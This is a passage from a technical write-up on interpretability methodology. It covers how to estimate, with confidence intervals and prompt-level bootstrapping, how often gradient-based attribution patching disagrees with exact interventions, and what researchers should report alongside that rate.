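The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when disagreements are rare. If the two attributions disagreed on none of the 200 components, it would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that the rate is known to be exactly zero. The Wilson interval would still allow a rate of up to 1.9%.

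A random sample of 200 neurons can easily miss a few important failures. If 14 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B had badly wrong estimates, the sample would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. A low disagreement rate therefore doesn't replace the bound on missed effects that Kramár and colleagues developed for AtP*.

The Wilson formula also assumes that every component was equally likely to be selected, so it doesn't apply directly to a weighted sample that favours large estimates.

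### Resampling whole prompts

If all 200 components come from one prompt, the interval applies only to other components on that prompt. It doesn't extend to other prompts, because components on one prompt share an original run and a final softmax, and the model's confidence on that prompt affects all their gradients. Zhang and colleagues found that errors on one prompt often share a sign, which is direct evidence that these errors aren't independent.

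Spreading the sample over more prompts helps. If the researcher tests m components on each prompt, and r is the correlation between the outcomes for two components on the same prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent outcomes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

The table uses r = 0.2 as an example and gives the number of independent outcomes that 200 tests would be equivalent to. The compute total counts four forward passes per prompt for attribution patching and one for each intervention.

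| Design | Variance factor | Equivalent independent outcomes | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 20 components each | 4.8 | 42 | 240 |
| 50 prompts, 4 components each | 1.6 | 125 | 400 |
| 200 prompts, 1 component each | 1.0 | 200 | 1,000 |

With ten prompts, the interval for a rate of 15% would be roughly 7% to 29% instead of 11% to 21%. The middle design requires two thirds more computation and provides three times as much information.

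A researcher doesn't need to know r to get an interval. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw as many prompts as the study used, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, keep all of its tested components together.
3. Recompute the disagreement rate.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

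Resampling components one by one would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. Bootstrapping over prompts also tends to make the interval too narrow when there are only a few prompts.

Zhang and colleagues use 20,000 draws and resample groups of related prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* builds 100 resampled datasets and repeats the whole circuit search on each. In that paper, exact effects on single inputs varied strongly between prompts, so we should expect some variation in a disagreement rate even when the gradient method itself is stable.

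Sometimes even a prompt is too small a unit to resample. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and it treats the templates separately in its experiments. A hundred prompts from one template are therefore good evidence about that template but much weaker evidence about the task. A claim about the task needs several templates, and the bootstrap should draw templates first, then prompts within each.

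The same problem arises with components. If the 200 tests cover the same 20 heads on each of ten prompts, each head's errors may recur across prompts, so the sample provides evidence from only 20 heads about the model's other heads.

### What to state alongside the rate

A disagreement rate of 15% means little unless readers know what the researcher changed and what counted as a disagreement. The closest existing guidance is a ten-item checklist for feature attribution that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026. The table compares the checklist with what researchers need to report alongside a disagreement rate, and includes an invented example.

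| Item | Example | Nearest checklist item |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Logit difference between the two names | R1, model and scalar output |
| Component | Output of each attention head at the last position | R2, feature granularity |
| Replacement | Same head's output on a prompt with the names swapped | R3 and R4, baseline and perturbation distribution |
| Direction | Corrupted values into the clean run, with gradients from the clean run | None that asks for it directly |
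| Tolerance and floor | 25% of the effect, floor of 0.02 | None |
| Sampling rule | Four heads drawn at random on each of 50 prompts | R7 in part, sample counts and seeds |
| Interval | 95%, from resampling prompts | R7, uncertainty |
| Breakdown | Separate rates for early, middle and late layers | None |

The gaps are understandable because Sarpong and Commey wrote the checklist for scores assigned to input features, where layers and patching directions hardly arise. They treat research on a network's internal parts only as a boundary case. The missing tolerance matters more, because R9 calls for a measure of faithfulness, such as infidelity, which gives an average error but doesn't show how many features have bad scores.

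R9 also calls for a measure of stability, such as how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. A stable explanation isn't necessarily accurate. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable, and the same is true of a zero gradient on a plateau.

Under R10, researchers should name the failure modes that could plausibly apply, including saturation. A disagreement rate would turn part of that statement into a measurement. It wouldn't show that saturation caused the disagreement, since the metric or the replacement could also be responsible.

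The breakdown by component type matters because a combined rate depends on how many of each type are sampled. Suppose 5% of head estimates and 30% of neuron estimates exceed the tolerance. For the same model, a sample with equal numbers of each gives a combined rate of 17.5%, while a sample with nine neurons for every head gives 27.5%. The contrast is realistic, because Zhang and Wang found that the median error in Pythia-410M was about eight times as large for neurons taken before the activation function as for heads.

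Smaller groups also have wider intervals. A sample of 200 components spread over 32 layers has about six per layer, and if one of the six shows a disagreement, the interval for that layer's rate is 3% to 56%. Pooling the layers into three groups is more informative unless the sample is much larger. Anyone who searches many subgroups for the highest rate should also correct for the number of comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues did for the 360 comparisons in their main experiment.

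Publishing every pair of Δ and Δ̂ is better still, because readers can then apply their own tolerance and recompute the other measures, which they can't do from summary numbers.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of disagreement in this field, compared six explanation methods with one another on four datasets. It did not measure the disagreement rate discussed in this section. Four of the methods use gradients. The other two are LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's output on altered inputs, and KernelSHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution over many combinations of features.

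Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought that the sizes of scores from different methods aren't directly comparable. The researchers therefore based their six measures of disagreement on the top features, their signs and their order, and left size out. But a gradient estimate and an intervention effect are both changes in the same metric for the same replacement, so their sizes can be compared, and leaving size out would discard useful information.

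Some of the measures also give high scores by construction. On a dataset about criminal defendants with seven features, the researchers measured how many of their top five features two methods had in common. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three features, so the score can't be below 60%, and random rankings would average 71%. A second measure, the share of top features in exactly the same position, would average only 14% for random rankings. The first measure showed more agreement than the second, as expected from chance alone. Top-k overlap in patching needs the same caution whenever k is a large share of the components.

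On tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but agreement between the two pairs was poor. Much of this split probably arises because the second pair multiplies by the activation change and the first doesn't. That difference can make methods from different pairs disagree even on a linear model. Methods in the same pair can also agree when both are wrong, as the gradient and SmoothGrad do on the plateau of the clipped ramp.

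Sarpong and Commey attribute the median rank correlation mentioned earlier to this study, but the results vary too much for one number to be useful. On images, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when the features were large regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on single pixels.

Sarpong and Commey recommend checking, before calling two methods inconsistent, that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, use the same baseline and definition of a missing feature, and have small numerical errors. A comparison of Δ̂ with Δ meets most of these conditions if both use the same replacement and the same run, so it is easier to interpret than most comparisons between explanation methods.

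Comparing gradient and intervention attributions also provides a reference value, because an intervention can measure how far the output moves when one feature takes a given value, though not which features matter in combination. By contrast, when Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

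*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective. Agreement on a network trained this way would be weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate, because the training rewards agreement. Interventions would still provide an independent test of their accuracy.

### Current practice

Most comparisons of gradients with interventions report how well gradients preserve the ranking of effects. Kramár and colleagues counted the interventions needed to find the largest effects, Syed and colleagues gave an R² for edge scores, and other studies use rank correlations or top-k overlap. According to Dhawan, benchmarks for circuit discovery evaluate the selected circuit rather than the separate estimates, using either networks with a known circuit built in or measures of faithfulness. For input features, Sarpong and Commey recommend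 Quantus, a toolkit that computes measures of faithfulness and stability.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to full reporting, giving relative summed error, top-ten recall, and intervals from resampled prompt groups. But they report average errors, not the share of components whose error exceeds a tolerance. Zhang and Wang set a tolerance, but only to test their reliability score, and readers have to work out the share of bad estimates from their detection figures.

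No benchmark or tool seems to report a disagreement rate with a stated tolerance, a random sample and an interval that accounts for shared prompts. More generally, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* observes that researchers seldom report uncertainty for circuits. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that a 2025 list of open problems in the field includes whether the first-order approximation behind attribution patching is adequate.

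Anyone who already verifies the top-ranked components by exact patching has little extra work to do, because they only need to patch a weighted random sample of the remaining components.
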